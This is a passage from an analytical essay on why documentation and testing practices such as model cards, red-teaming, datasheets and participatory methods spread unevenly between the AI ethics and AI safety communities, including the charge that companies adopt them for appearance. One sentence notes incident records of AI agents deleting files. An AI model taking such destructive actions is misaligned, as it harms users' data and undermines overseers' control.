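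The public had begun to press companies earlier. By 2020 many technology companies had published ethical principles, but Brundage and colleagues wrote that outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies followed them. This had led to accusations of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to improve a company's image. Companies could offer a model card or a red team as something more concrete than principles.

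Customers can apply pressure too, especially businesses, which may be one reason why IBM discloses so much more than most frontier developers.

The EU's documentation rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, which will provide a better test of how much the law matters. If legal pressure is the main cause, many companies that have never written a datasheet should start then, whatever they think of AI ethics. Outsiders may find this hard to confirm, because companies won't have to publish the documents.

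### Adoption for appearance

A less flattering explanation is that companies adopt the practices to look responsible. The usual reference for this idea is a 1977 article on organisations in general by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. If this idea applies here, companies can be expected to favour practices that outsiders can see and to put as little effort as possible into the parts that nobody checks.

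There is some evidence that people adopt the form of documentation without the content. Winecoff and Bogen report that people who write documentation sometimes copy text from another system's documents, or leave a question blank because finding the answer would take too long. Some public model cards give the wrong licence, so a reader who trusts the card could accidentally break the licence's terms. The label "Model Card" on Hugging Face, which often sits above an ordinary README file, looks like another example.

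An overworked engineer and a cynical company can produce the same bad document. Winecoff and Bogen blame much of the copying on time pressure and poor incentives rather than a wish to deceive. A thin card therefore shows that the company didn't value it much, but not why the company published it.

The wish to look good also can't fully explain the most detailed system cards. Some developers pay for expensive tests and then publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2. A company that only wanted to look good would have tested less and withheld the bad results. But a company could want to find real dangers and also enjoy the good publicity.

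### Why a joint agenda is harder to agree on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between the two communities as partly a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. This competition may help explain why they haven't combined their research, since money or news coverage that goes to one problem isn't available for the other. Developers don't face the same limit with a system card, because they can add pages to cover both.

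Roytburg and Miller think the separation they measured comes from the standard complaints the two communities make about each other. Ethics researchers object that concern about human extinction takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already hurting, and keeps postponing justice for them. Engineers object that "justice" and "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. A researcher who agrees with either complaint has little reason to want a joint project, but may be willing to use the same red-teaming software.

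Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would test whether a model resists jailbreaks and also treats groups fairly. Suppose two models take this test. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed | 2% | 6% |
| Gap between men and women in wrongly rejected job applications | 10 points | 2 points |

A system card can print both rows. But if the benchmark must produce a single score, its designers have to decide how many successful jailbreaks are as bad as one point of unfairness. They could instead set a minimum standard for each row, but they would still have to agree on the two minimums. A conference that can accept only one of two papers faces the same problem, as does a foundation with one grant to give. Roytburg and Miller want the benchmark partly because it would force people to confront such trade-offs.

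Whoever organises the shared practices still has to rank harms. A red team has limited hours, so its organisers must choose which harms to test for. At DEF CON in 2023, someone had to decide how many points each kind of failure was worth. OpenAI set a capability threshold for cyberattacks but not for bias. The two communities can therefore share these practices without agreeing on which harms matter most, but the company that carries them out makes that choice for them.

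Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this sort of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". Each group works on its own part, such as fairness or alignment, and nobody asks how the parts affect each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that this can keep a coalition together. The danger is that the groups miss problems involving both parts, such as discrimination by an AI agent that sorts job applications.

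The evidence that money and rivalry caused the separation is still thin. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding, though they suspect it may be one of the main causes of the worst hostility. Another explanation is that ethics and safety researchers often train in different departments, apply to different funders and go to different conferences, and people rarely write papers with someone they have never met. This would keep joint papers rare even if the two groups agreed about everything.

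Funding joint work could show whether lack of contact or disagreement about harms kept the two fields from forming joint research agendas. Roytburg and Miller suggest workshops that accept only papers co-written by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. If the workshops produce many good papers, lack of contact was probably the main obstacle. If the researchers meet and still can't agree on what to study, the disagreement about harms is the more likely cause.

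### Two practices that travelled less

Datasheets spread less than model cards and red-teaming, and so did participatory methods, in which affected people help design or judge a system. Any good explanation of why model cards and red-teaming succeeded should also explain why these two did worse.

| Explanation | Datasheets | Participatory methods |
|---|---|---|
| The form leaves the harm open | Fits partly: many questions are specifically about privacy and consent | Doesn't fit: participants can raise any harm they like |
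| The method comes from a third field | Doesn't fit: the idea comes from electronics | Doesn't fit: participatory design is older than AI ethics |
| Companies are the meeting place | Fits: a frank datasheet can help rivals and people who sue | Fits: outsiders with a real say can delay a release |
| Governments and customers demand it | Fits so far: the EU's requirement hasn't started | Probably fits: most rules ask for documents and tests |
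| Companies adopt it for appearance | Fits badly: a vague datasheet would be cheap to publish | Fits badly: so would a token consultation |

Of the explanations compared here, convenience to companies fits best. Model cards and red-teaming let a company keep control of what it discloses and when it releases a product. Datasheets threaten its control over disclosure, and participatory methods threaten its control over release timing. Outside pressure also fits fairly well, and the two explanations support each other because companies most need pressure to adopt practices that are inconvenient.

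This test covers only two practices. The evidence on participatory methods comes from research papers, so it may leave out companies that consult people without writing it up.

A simpler reason safety researchers seldom use participatory methods is that they may not know whom to invite. Hiring software mostly affects job applicants, and a researcher can find some of them, but human extinction would affect everyone, including people who haven't been born. Wang notes that talk of existential risk treats all of humanity as the potential victim, while other communities insist on asking whose safety is at stake.

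This doesn't entirely excuse safety researchers. They already collect people's opinions to train models, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider the study of human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields. But choosing between two replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, is a much smaller role than helping decide what a model should be for, and ordinary users could reasonably have a say in that decision.

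### The objection that companies captured the practices

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that the spread of the practices was not a success, because companies advertised how careful they are by using model cards, which their critics had designed to expose unfairness.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that companies and other groups may mention the other community's concerns as cover, without changing their own priorities. They favour cooperation but concede that open confrontation may sometimes be more useful, particularly where a compromise would only help somebody look ethical or safe.

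The objection is strong for model cards but much weaker for some of the other practices. Red-teaming didn't start in AI ethics, so companies couldn't have captured it from there. The AI Incident Database still records wrongful arrests as well as cases of AI agents deleting files. Even with model cards, there was less to lose than the objection suggests, because most developers who filled one in never reported separate results for each group.

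Defenders of the practices can reply that a shared form gives outsiders something to check. Brundage and colleagues hoped that their mechanisms would let users, campaigners and politicians make more specific demands of developers, and to some extent this has happened. Before developers published reports on their tests, critics could complain only that they were secretive. Reed and colleagues could list what was missing from three companies' reports, and the EU's code now calls for much of it. Critics can also easily show that results by group have been dropped, because the original template had a section for them.

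Brundage and colleagues acknowledged three reasons why checkable claims won't be enough to make developers behave well. Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, so an outsider may be able to confirm a score on one test but not that a system is safe. People may not bother to check. And even if someone proves a claim false, the people the system harms may lack the power to change anything.

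The third reason, which supports the critics, is that the same practice can give one community a good deal of influence and the other very little. If an outside tester finds that a model is better at cyberattacks than its developer said, governments and other companies have strong reasons to act. If the tester finds that the model treats disabled applicants badly, the applicants may never hear about it, and few of them could do much if they did.

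The charge of capture seems fair for frontier developers' cards but too harsh for the practices as a group. Outside the companies, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools still serve the original purpose of model cards, although students who looked for published audits found very few.
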